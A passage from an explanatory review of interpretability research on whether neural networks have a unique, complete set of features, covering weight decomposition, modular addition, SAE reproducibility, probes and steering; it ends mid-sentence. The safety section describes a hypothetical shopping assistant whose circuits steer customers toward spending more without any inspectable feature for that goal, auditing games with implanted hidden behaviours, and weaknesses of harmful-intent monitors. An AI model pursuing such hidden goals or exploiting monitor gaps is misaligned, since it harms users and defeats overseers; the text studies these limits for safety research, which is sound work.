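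Decomposing the weights avoids the double counting in the animal example. Suppose one subcomponent reads "elephant" and writes a fact about elephants, while another reads "size" and writes something about size. When an elephant is present, the first reads 1 and the second reads the elephant's size. Both values are correct, and we can add the two results because the sum is over parts of the weights. The directions that subcomponents read don't have to add up to the activation vector. Bushnaq therefore expects this approach to reveal both kinds of feature.

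There are many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs further rules. Bushnaq and colleagues want as few subcomponents as possible to be necessary for any given token. A second network predicts each subcomponent's importance g for that token, from 0 to 1. They then run the model with altered weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and train the subcomponents so that the output stays nearly the same. An important subcomponent must remain fully active, but an unimportant one can have any strength from 0 to 1. Some of the strengths are random, and others come from a search for the combination that does the most damage.

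A layer with a single weight of 1, which copies its input x, shows why the rule has to cover every combination. We could split this weight into three invented parts that add up to it, with weight 1 for texts about Monday, weight 1 for texts about Tuesday, and a leftover weight of −1. Using only the Monday part for texts about Monday gives the correct output. But the rule also allows the Tuesday part to be active, which makes the output 2x, so the invented parts fail the test. A single part with weight 1 passes. Without the rule, a method could memorise a separate part for every input and reveal nothing about the network.

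Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Many had a recognisable role. One in an attention layer, for example, responded to the word "it". Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel, and most subcomponents in them extended over several heads, so the parts the method found did not match the units of the architecture. One pair, for instance, helped several heads attend to recent tokens.

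The method also seems to resist feature splitting. With eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their latents. In the smaller of two per-layer transcoders, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one. The corresponding figure for subcomponents in the smallest and largest weight decompositions was 2.7%. The number of parts therefore depends less on the researcher's choice than it does for an SAE.

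But the description is far from complete. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. With only the subcomponents that had some importance for each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search also showed that the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still ruin the output together. The divergence between the altered and original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320. Some subcomponents were also not atomic, because they took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the value they read was positive or negative.

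In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about. Their results come from a much smaller model, and they expect to find new problems in larger ones.

### Is there only one simplest graph?

If we score graphs by counting whole arrows, there is always a simplest graph, but two graphs can tie. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, p and q, and later circuits read p + q and p − q. With p and q as the layer's nodes, the graph has two arrows into the layer and four out of it. With p + q and p − q as the nodes, it has four in and two out. Both graphs have six arrows. If another circuit reads p alone, the first graph needs one more arrow and the second needs two, which breaks the tie.

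The ranking can also depend on small details. In the table for the animals, the attribute dictionary is simpler, with 50,050 arrows against 51,000 for the animal dictionary. If we remove one of the 50 attribute circuits, the animal dictionary becomes simpler, with 50,000 arrows against 50,049. It would be odd if losing one circuit about furriness changed the model's basic features from attributes to animals. The remaining circuits still read the same directions, which is a reason to treat those directions as the facts and the choice of nodes as a convention.

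Counting arrows is one way to measure simplicity. We could also count nodes, ignore weak arrows or accept a simpler graph that predicts the output less accurately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Their method shortens the description of the weights a model uses on each input, and they regard this only as a proxy for shortening the description of the computation.

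The rule about combinations raises a similar question, because a strong enough search can exploit tiny effects in almost inactive circuits. If we require descriptions to pass every such test, we may have to reject some that seem good. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which changes a researcher would realistically make to the model, so whether a decomposition counts as correct depends partly on the researcher's aims.

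They also tested whether different random seeds lead to the same decomposition. They matched each direction from one run to the most similar direction in another run, then averaged the similarities. This is more lenient than one-to-one matching, since two directions can be matched to the same one.

| What they compared | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained to match activations | 0.81 |
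| Cross-layer transcoders, trained to match activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Directions that subcomponents read, before training | 0.13 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower partly because the similarity of two subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Two subcomponents that scored 0.53 on each would score 0.28 overall.

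The same kinds of transcoder agreed much less between seeds when they had to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. We might expect the opposite if the features of the model were more definite than the features of the activations. One possible reason is that many different internal values lead to nearly the same output, so the output restricts the features less. As with SAEs, though, disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that several decompositions are equally good.

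Bushnaq and colleagues think it "quite possible" that a network has a whole space of optimal decompositions, all faithful to its computation. They add that calling any of them the true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Chughtai and Bushnaq were less cautious a year earlier, when they took a "ground truth set of features" for granted. A realist could still accept that there are many optimal decompositions, by counting only what they all share as facts about the model. In the example with p and q, both graphs have the same inputs to the layer and the same outputs to later circuits, and differ only in the nodes between.

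## Does the right set of features depend on what it is for?

If several decompositions describe a network equally well, a researcher who wants a list of features has to choose one. Some researchers think the choice should depend on what the list is for. Others think that a trained network has one true explanation, and that a researcher's aims only affect how much of it is worth knowing. Part of the dispute arises because the two sides don't always mean the same thing by "feature".

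### Four definitions

Researchers who define features usually call them the primitives of a network's computation. They compare the network to a compiled program and its features to the variables in the source code. The comparison assumes that the network implements one clean algorithm, which may be false.

Researchers often use the word "feature" for any noticeable property of the input that the network represents, if changing the representation alters the network's behaviour in a sensible way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives stricter conditions, adapted from Jacqueline Harding, for a network to represent a property. We must be able to predict the property from the activations, and the network must perform worse if we remove that information. The network must also be able to get the property wrong, so inserting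 the information into the activations for an input that lacks the property should make the network more likely to treat the input as having it.

Theorists often take features as given. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, for example, the features are the numbers the researchers feed in.

Chris Olah's team at Anthropic has used a fourth definition, in which a feature is something that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. In the forum thread *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, a reader asked what such a network would dedicate a neuron to, and noted that the team considers the definition flawed.

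The two-neuron network that computes |x| shows how far these definitions differ.

| Definition of a feature | What counts in this network |
|---|---|
| A variable in the network's computation | The positive part of x, its negative part, and their sum, the size of x |
| A property that the network represents and uses | The size of x, for example, but not its sign |
| A variable that a theory takes as given | x, if the theory treats x as the source of the data |
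| A property that a large enough network gives a neuron | In this layer, the positive and negative parts; in a later layer, possibly the size of x |

The sign doesn't meet the second definition because the next layer doesn't use it. No single ReLU neuron in the first layer can represent the size of x, however wide the layer is, because a ReLU neuron's response is flat on one side. Two researchers could therefore agree about everything this network does and still disagree about whether it has a feature for sign.

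### Eggs and cubes

Suppose we train an image network to name four kinds of object: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. We study one of its layers on twenty images. One direction in the layer carries colour, u, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue. A perpendicular direction carries shape, v, which is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The next layer computes a score for each name:

$$\text{red cube: } u+v \qquad \text{red egg: } u-v \qquad \text{blue cube: } -u+v \qquad \text{blue egg: } -u-v$$

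The network also picks up minor clues, such as a furry surface, which we can ignore.

We could describe the layer with two features, colour and shape. We could also use four, one for each kind of object, or twenty, one for each image. All three descriptions give the right name for every image we studied.

On a purpose-relative view, each of these descriptions can be the right one. The two-feature description is right if we want the variables of the network's program. The four-feature description resembles a software testing technique in which engineers divide the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test each class. If we can confirm that the network treats all blue eggs alike, we can check its robustness in four cases instead of one image at a time. Even a list of single items is sometimes the best description. A network that can give the birth dates of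 celebrities has probably memorised them, and no shorter rule would produce them.

But the three descriptions are equally good only for the twenty images. The activation vector halfway between a blue egg, (−1, −1), and a red cube, (1, 1), is (0, 0), so the network gives all four names the same score. The description by colour and shape predicts this tie. If we treat the four kinds as separate features, the vector is half "blue egg" and half "red cube", and we would expect the other two names to score lower. The list of twenty images makes no prediction for this vector.

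We could build another network that has a separate detector for each kind of object. It would name the twenty images just as well, but the four-feature description, rather than colour and shape, would predict its response to mixtures. The example therefore shows that a coarse description can be good enough for a given purpose, but not that the alternatives are as accurate as colour and shape.

### Three accounts of modular addition

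Most features we can confidently call computational primitives come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks. The best-studied task is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers have explained one step of this computation in three different ways.

For a clock with p hours, the network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/p for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it needs the cosine of the combined angle:

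$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The right-hand side contains products, which a single ReLU neuron can't compute.

Nanda and colleagues gave the first account in 2023. They ran the MLP on every possible pair of numbers and argued that multiplication described the results well, without explaining how the neurons multiplied. A later hypothesis filled this gap with the identity

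$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2$$

On this account, groups of ReLU neurons approximate the two squares with straight line segments, as the ten neurons in an earlier example do for x².

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the MLP was doing something else, namely numerical integration. In the simplest case, each neuron has its own angle φ and receives

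$$\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi) = 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)$$

The first factor on the right affects only the strength of the final result, so we can leave it out. After the ReLU, the neuron adds to the score of each possible answer c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ). If the layer has many neurons with evenly spread angles, their total is close to an integral:

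$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23 \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is largest when c is the correct answer. The neurons work like the thin strips we add up to estimate the area under a curve. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a workshop version of this work, presents the result as correcting the common idea that neurons are merely on-off switches.

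Calling the MLP a multiplier is roughly compatible with either of the later accounts, because it describes the result but not the method. That description might be enough for someone who only wants to know what the MLP contributes. But squares and integration are competing claims about the same neurons, and we can check them against the weights.

In the workshop paper's networks, both numbers enter through the same weights, so each neuron receives some function of a plus the same function of b. Swapping a and b leaves this sum unchanged but reverses the sign of cos(wa) − cos(wb), so no neuron can receive the difference that the squares account requires. Integration instead requires a neuron's outgoing angle to be twice its incoming angle, a relationship we can measure.

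Yip and colleagues' purpose affected what they looked for. They wanted to prove a limit on the MLP's behavior in time proportional to the number of parameters. Trying every pair of numbers takes much longer, and describing the MLP as a multiplier gives no shortcut because it doesn't explain the neurons. This aim led them to a more detailed account, but whether the network performs integration does not depend on that aim.

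Other disagreements about modular addition concern different networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how Zhong and colleagues changed the training settings and obtained a second mechanism, which they called the "pizza" to distinguish it from the earlier "clock". Some networks contained both. Because the pizza and the clock are different mechanisms, these results don't show that one mechanism has several correct descriptions.

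### Meaning as use in the network

Networks that add numbers may have neater primitives than language models do. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) argues that a language model's computation may not reduce to a list of features. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was expressing a personal view.

Smith distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, which Smith considers well supported, is that models represent many of their variables as directions. The strong version is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Finding more directions does little to support the strong version, because researchers have mostly looked for variables represented as directions.

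Many researchers also assume that each direction has one meaning that we can understand in isolation. If this and the strong hypothesis were both true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would describe the whole model. But a variable can have a definite role without corresponding to any property of the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and we can understand the counter only by looking at the loop that uses it.

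A model's computation might also contain knowledge that the model doesn't represent explicitly, an idea Smith takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through later positions favours it. We may find the decision stored in the program, but no variable that contains the reason for it. Similarly, many small circuits might together make a model move its knights correctly without any direction that represents the rule for knights.

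Smith proposes, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. When Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several SAE latents seemed to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested narrower meanings. The same latent can have different roles in different places, so Smith doesn't conclude that these latents had the narrower meanings in the grammar circuit.

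This makes a latent's meaning relative to a circuit, not to a researcher. Two people with different aims who study the same grammar circuit should find that the latent does the same thing there. But their aims might lead them to study different circuits, and then they could label the latent differently without either being wrong.

Smith also points out that we can predict what a calculator will do by thinking about arithmetic, whatever happens inside it. If prediction is all we want, a description may not need to match the internal steps.

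### The case for one true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. An explanation must also state what the activations should be at each layer, and it is explanatorily faithful to the extent that these closely match the real ones on a given set of inputs. By this definition, how well an explanation fits a network doesn't depend on whether anyone has a use for the explanation.

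Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal explanation of a model's behaviour, in terms of the structures it has learned, its "ur-explanation". Their argument that it exists adapts Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific realism, which held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They begin by arguing that a network that performs well on new data would be miraculously lucky if its internal variables had nothing to do with the structure of the world.

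They then apply the argument to the researcher. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and its variables behave as expected when we change them, it would be a strange coincidence if the network worked differently. They cite the modular addition work of Nanda and colleagues as a success. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique, and that we should be realists about features as the variables of a computation.

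This view explains more easily than a purely pragmatic one why the squares account of modular addition is wrong about the neurons in Yip and colleagues' networks, even though it gives the right sums. The account would satisfy someone who only wanted to predict those sums.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless accept that the *best* explanation depends on which concepts the person who wants it already has, and on whether that person aims to make crude changes to a model, guarantee its performance or satisfy curiosity. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. The disagreement is therefore about uniqueness, since both sides agree that purposes matter.

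The argument from miracles is weaker on that point, because if two explanations make the same correct predictions, their success supports both equally. Faithfulness alone doesn't pick out a useful explanation either. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, every network has a trivial explanation, which is the complete record of its arithmetic for an input. This record matches every activation exactly, but it is no shorter than the computation it describes. To prefer a shorter explanation, we need a standard of brevity as well as fit.

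People who say that the right features depend on the purpose may mean that a purpose helps us choose among true descriptions, that it sets the standard a description must meet, or that it determines what the features are. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

### Choosing among true descriptions

One of the two formulas for XOR in an earlier section uses the neurons n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and n₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). When the inputs are 0 or 1, n₁ counts how many of them are 1, and n₂ is 1 only if both are, which logicians call AND. The output is n₁ − 2n₂. We can also describe the same layer with AND and OR, where OR is 1 if at least one input is 1:

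| Inputs equal to 1 | Count | AND | OR | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The activation vector is the same in both descriptions, but the directions differ:

$$(n_1, n_2) \;=\; \text{count}\cdot(1,0) + \text{AND}\cdot(0,1) \;=\; \text{OR}\cdot(1,0) + \text{AND}\cdot(1,1)$$

The output is count − 2·AND in one description and OR − AND in the other. Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly. They also predict the result of any change to the two neurons, because each can be converted into the other.

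The effect of AND on the output depends on which other variable we hold fixed. If we raise AND by 1, the output falls by 2 when the count is fixed and by 1 when OR is fixed. An engineer who designs logic circuits might prefer to use OR and AND as the features, while someone who wants to know what each neuron does might prefer the count and AND.

Examples like this support the claim that which true description to use depends on the purpose. They also count against there being a unique explanation, at least if different lists of variables count as different explanations. A realist could reply that the descriptions are two ways of writing down one explanation, just as a position can be given in metres or feet. The explanation would then be unique even though the list of features is not.

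Yao and Hagar (2023), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, raise a related problem for scientists who want to make discoveries by adopting the features a network has captured, instead of just using its outputs. They point out that these scientists must choose between mathematical, diagnostic and real-world features, and that the choice is not unique. In a network trained on medical scans, for instance, these might be a direction that summarises the images well, a pattern that helps to identify patients with a disease, and a tumour. The same network could contain all three, so a scientist's interests could justify reporting one of them without implying that the others were absent.

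Even a stated purpose may not narrow the choice to one set of features. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) fixed the behaviour to be explained and applied the field's own criteria for a good explanation. In small networks, including one for XOR, they found incompatible explanations, each giving an algorithm and its location in the network, that met the same criteria.

Méloux and colleagues find that the usual criteria don't identify a unique explanation of a network. They suggest that this may be acceptable if we only want to predict or control the network, but that it is a problem if we want to understand it. One remedy they consider is stricter criteria. Their result is awkward for both sides of the dispute, because fixing the goal doesn't identify a unique explanation either.

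### Setting the standard

Suppose a network computes x + 0.01z, and both x and z usually lie between −1 and 1. We can describe the network with x alone if we can tolerate errors of 0.05, but we have to include z if we can tolerate only 0.001.

The right set of features also depends on how we measure the error. Suppose instead that z is zero on almost every input but reaches 1,000 on one input in a million. If we leave z out, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the largest error is 10. A researcher who wants to describe ordinary behaviour can drop z, but one who has to guarantee that the output is never off by more than 1 has to keep it.

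The definition of explanatory faithfulness also requires activations to match "closely" without specifying how to measure closeness. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's activation by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network's output stays the same, but an explanation that was wrong by 0.1 about that neuron is now wrong by 10. To avoid this dependence on scale, we could measure how much an explanation's errors change the output, but then we would have to decide which outputs matter and whether to average over them.

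Researchers sometimes set a standard for features without stating a purpose. Training an SAE assumes that features are sparse and linear. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, popular designs such as TopK and JumpReLU also assume that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important. An SAE therefore finds the best dictionary by a standard that its designer chose, even if the researcher believes that the data alone determined it.

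The standard can even affect whether two networks have the same features. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* fitted one formula to the first-layer neurons of many networks, with different seeds, depths and architectures. In every network, each of these neurons received the sum of a wave that depended on a and a wave that depended on b. At this level, the networks all use the same kind of feature, but a more detailed comparison can still separate clock networks from pizza networks. Neither comparison is wrong, because high-level and low-level descriptions serve different explanatory goals, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* points out.

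This is the best-supported claim about purpose, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept much of it. Even if it is true, facts can still determine which features we need. For example, once we require every error to stay below 1, the weights and the possible inputs determine whether our description has to include z.

### Does a purpose make features what they are?

A more radical claim is that a network has no features until somebody wants to explain it. This is partly true of labels. Suppose a latent activates for wolves, huskies and some German shepherds. We might call it "husky" when sorting photographs of pets, or "wolf-like animal" when studying wildlife. But the same photographs would activate the latent in either case, and it would have the same effect on the next layer.

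Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. If Smith is right, defining a feature as whatever corresponds to one simple concept won't give a unique list of features. We can still find out whether a model responds to all dogs along one direction or to each breed along its own.

The radical claim also holds for the features a theorist assumes. Elhage and colleagues chose the five features in their toy data, and those features existed whether or not the trained network represented them. They are facts about the data, so they aren't evidence about whether the features of a trained network depend on anyone's purpose.

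A better argument for the claim starts by defining features as the variables in the simplest adequate description of a network. If our purposes determine what is simple and adequate, they also determine which variables are features. In the example above, z is a feature for the researcher who needs a guarantee but not for the one who doesn't.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only about which variables deserve to be called features. The network has the same weight of 0.01 on z for both researchers, and z still reaches 1,000 on the same rare input. The circuits in Bushnaq's model of animals and attributes also read the same directions whichever set we prefer as features. These examples give no evidence that a purpose changes what a network computes.

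### What every purpose has to respect

If two descriptions of a network make different predictions about some input, or about the result of changing its activations, we can run the network and reject at least one of them. For the eggs and cubes, the test was a vector halfway between two kinds of object. For the curve that Chughtai and Bushnaq describe, it was a point off the curve. In both cases, descriptions that seemed equally good on the original data made different predictions elsewhere, and whether a prediction was correct did not depend on what the description was for.

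If two descriptions predict the same result for every possible input and every change to the network, as the two descriptions of the XOR network do, no experiment on the network can favour one of them. We can then choose the more convenient one or keep only what they have in common. For the XOR network, the common part is that the layer carries two independent numbers and the output depends on n₁ − 2n₂.

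Real tests cover only some of the possible inputs and changes, so our purpose can still affect which errors we find and which we accept. For example, ordinary images may never give a network activations halfway between those for a blue egg and those for a red cube. Someone describing how the network handles ordinary images can ignore that point, but someone who steers the network by adding directions to its activations might well reach it.

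## Which safety tasks need a canonical set of features?

A canonical set of features is unique, complete and atomic, but a safety task may need only some of these properties, or none.

| Task | Unique? | Complete? | Atomic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a model by checking every feature | Only if the verdict depends on the dictionary | Yes | Not in itself |
| Find one worrying representation | No | No | No |
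| Monitor for a known concept | No | Only for that concept | No |
| Steer behaviour | No | No | Helps to limit side effects |

### Checking every feature

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues gave a safety reason for wanting a full list of features. Developers would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but they can't test every input. With a complete list, they could make claims about all of a model's features at once, which the paper calls a "universal quantifier" over the units of its computation. Elhage and colleagues also hoped to catch "unknown unknowns", problems nobody had thought to look for. This plan is known as enumerative safety.

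Superposition means that listing a model's neurons does not list its features, so Elhage and colleagues considered training models without superposition, finding an overcomplete dictionary after training, or combining the two. They expected models trained without superposition to perform much worse.

They also noted that a list wouldn't be enough. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel, so the presence of a deception feature isn't alarming in itself. It would be more useful to claim that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, but that requires understanding the circuits too.

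It is also hard to tell whether a list of features is complete. Leaving out a very rare feature barely raises an SAE's average error, and leaving out one that never occurs in its training data doesn't raise that error at all. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and a dangerous behaviour could depend on an equally rare feature. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

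A certificate doesn't need a unique list of features if every complete list leads to the same verdict. But verdicts can differ if we judge features one at a time. For example, a model might lie only when a question is about money and the user can't check the answer. One dictionary might have a latent for each condition, and neither would look alarming. Another might have a single latent for the combination, which an inspector could link to the lies. More atomic features don't solve this, because the lying depends on a combination of features, and an SAE with a million latents has about 500 billion pairs to check.

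### Goals that no feature represents

Enumerative safety assumes that a model represents nearly everything it knows as directions (the strong hypothesis) and that we can understand each direction. Smith objects that even a complete list of features could miss a model's goals, because a system can pursue a goal without representing it. Many animals, for example, behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do so through a large number of separate behaviours, none of which requires a representation of that goal.

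A shopping assistant could work in a similar way. One circuit might make it recommend the most expensive product when the customer hasn't named a budget, another might make it leave cheaper alternatives out of long answers, and a third might make it mention discounts only when asked. The model would have features for budgets, answer length and discounts, but none for making customers spend more, so an inspector could check every feature and still miss that tendency.

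Smith's argument doesn't show that language models have hidden goals of this kind. We might also discover the tendency by studying the three circuits together, but that would require analyzing how circuits combine, which is much harder than reading through a list of features.

The objection applies to claims that a model contains nothing of a certain kind (exhaustive guarantees), but not to proofs that it contains at least one thing of that kind (existence proofs).

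### Finding one example

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, is mostly evidence of this second kind. It reports features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power seeking and dangerous information. Changing these features changed the model's outputs in ways that matched the features' descriptions. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that any of the features are "*actually* useful for safety".

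Such a finding would still hold even if another SAE divided the same region differently or both SAEs missed thousands of other features. Failing to find a feature is much weaker evidence, because the dictionary may lack it.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers can't name the concept in advance. For example, a researcher might ask what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem, or which concepts predict how many people click on a headline. An SAE provides a list of candidate concepts to test, which can be useful even if it is incomplete.

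One way to measure this usefulness is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and test whether a tool helps an auditor find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary with how the researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

Even an existence proof requires more evidence than a matching direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined small SAEs with 128 atoms. In the better of two SAEs, two atoms had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 to the features they matched, yet neither was active on any of 500 samples that contained the feature. A comparison of directions alone would have counted both as successes.

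### Monitoring for a known concept

If we already know what to look for, we can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum w·h of the activations h and flags the input when the sum passes a threshold. Training it means learning one direction, w, from labelled examples, which doesn't require a dictionary.

An SAE might still help a probe learn from very few examples if one latent already stands for the concept, even though the SAE's code can't contain information that the activation vector lacks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the SAE latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those latents.

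They then asked whether a practitioner with five ordinary methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each task, the practitioner would choose whichever method did best on validation data. With plenty of clean data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAE probes brought no average improvement when there were few examples or when one class was rare, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

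Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as text in a different language, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One SAE probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's score on the new kind of text by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

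In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly reported that SAEs underperformed at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test data differed from the training data.

These results concern current SAEs, and a canonical dictionary might do better. But a monitor for harmful intent would not use the thousands of other features in that dictionary. It must, however, cover the whole concept of harmful intent. If a "dog" latent is inactive for poodles, a monitor based on that latent will miss every poodle, whereas we can train a probe on examples that include them.

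### Steering

A simple way to steer a model toward a concept is to average its activation vectors on texts with the concept, do the same for texts without it, and add the difference between the two averages to the residual stream. This also needs no dictionary. *AxBench* (2025) compared such methods with SAEs on 500 concepts. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Prompting, fine-tuning and, as Chanin notes, the difference between averages all beat SAE steering.

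Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They matched latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B to these tags and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one for all. On several sites, the SAEs then scored about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but they remained behind prompting.

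The SAE and LoRA scores aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's own list of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that theirs were easier. The experiment shows that an SAE can steer well towards some concepts, but not that it will have a suitable latent for a concept we choose in advance.

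Atomicity matters more for steering than for the other tasks. If we want a model to say more about blue things and the only available latent is for blue squares, steering with it will also make the model say more about squares. Even so, we only need one clean direction for blue, and the other latents in the dictionary don't have to be atomic.

### A dictionary for one task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) judged SAEs by comparing them with a dictionary built for a single task. In this task, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Earlier research on the task had identified three important attributes: the name to predict (IO), the repeated name (S) and which of the two comes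 first (Pos).

To build a supervised dictionary, they took 20,000 such sentences and computed an atom for each value of each attribute. The atom for "IO is Mary" is the average activation vector over sentences where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation vector is then approximately

$$h \approx \bar h + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

To change the model's answer from Mary to Alice, they subtracted Mary's atom from its activations and added Alice's. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then made the same prediction as it did with activations from a sentence that contained Alice. They checked the dictionary on another 5,000 sentences.

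An SAE can pass this test without containing the same atoms. Makelov and colleagues removed one latent and added another, choosing whichever pair brought the activation vector closest to the target. TopK SAEs trained on the task's sentences were competitive with the supervised dictionary, but less so when the researchers had to choose latents by how well they matched the names. SAEs with the original ReLU design were markedly worse, and worse still when trained on general web text. In another task, where GPT-2 completed a range of years with a later year, swapping two latents gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit.

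An SAE could score well on this test by memorising combinations of attributes. With 216 names, about 93,000 latents would be enough to give every combination of the three attributes its own latent, and swapping one latent would then replace the whole activation vector. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the vector each edit removed.

The SAEs were still incomplete. At one location where the model uses both names, they had a recognisable latent for up to 85% of the IO names but for no more than 10% of the S names, even though removing either name's information had about the same effect on the output. The atoms for IO names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, latents for more of the S names appeared. An SAE can therefore leave out features that affect the model's output because others at the same location are larger. These omissions did not prevent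 accurate edits elsewhere in the circuit, but they would be a serious flaw in a safety certificate.

The method requires researchers to know the relevant attributes beforehand, and both tasks use sentences that follow a fixed template. The method is therefore easier to apply to known risks than to unknown ones.

### Could a second team repeat the audit?

If one team reports that a latent makes a model write insecure code, a second team that trains its own SAE to check may not find that latent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main GPT-2 experiment, the average latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. If an audit relied on five latents picked at random, a new run would contain all five only about 24% of the time, assuming they reappear independently.

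Matching directions wouldn't be enough either, because the codes could still differ. Each team might flag 100 conversations, with only 60 in common, so they would agree on how common the problem is but not on which conversations have it.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect. For two image models, Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer and recorded the change in the model's output, δ. Li then did the same with the matching latent from an SAE with a different seed, giving a change δ′. The pair passed if

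$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of new images. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li matched latents to an SAE with random directions, or shuffled the matches among trained latents.

A similar error, measured at the layer where the SAE sits, shows why direction alone is a poor guide. It equals

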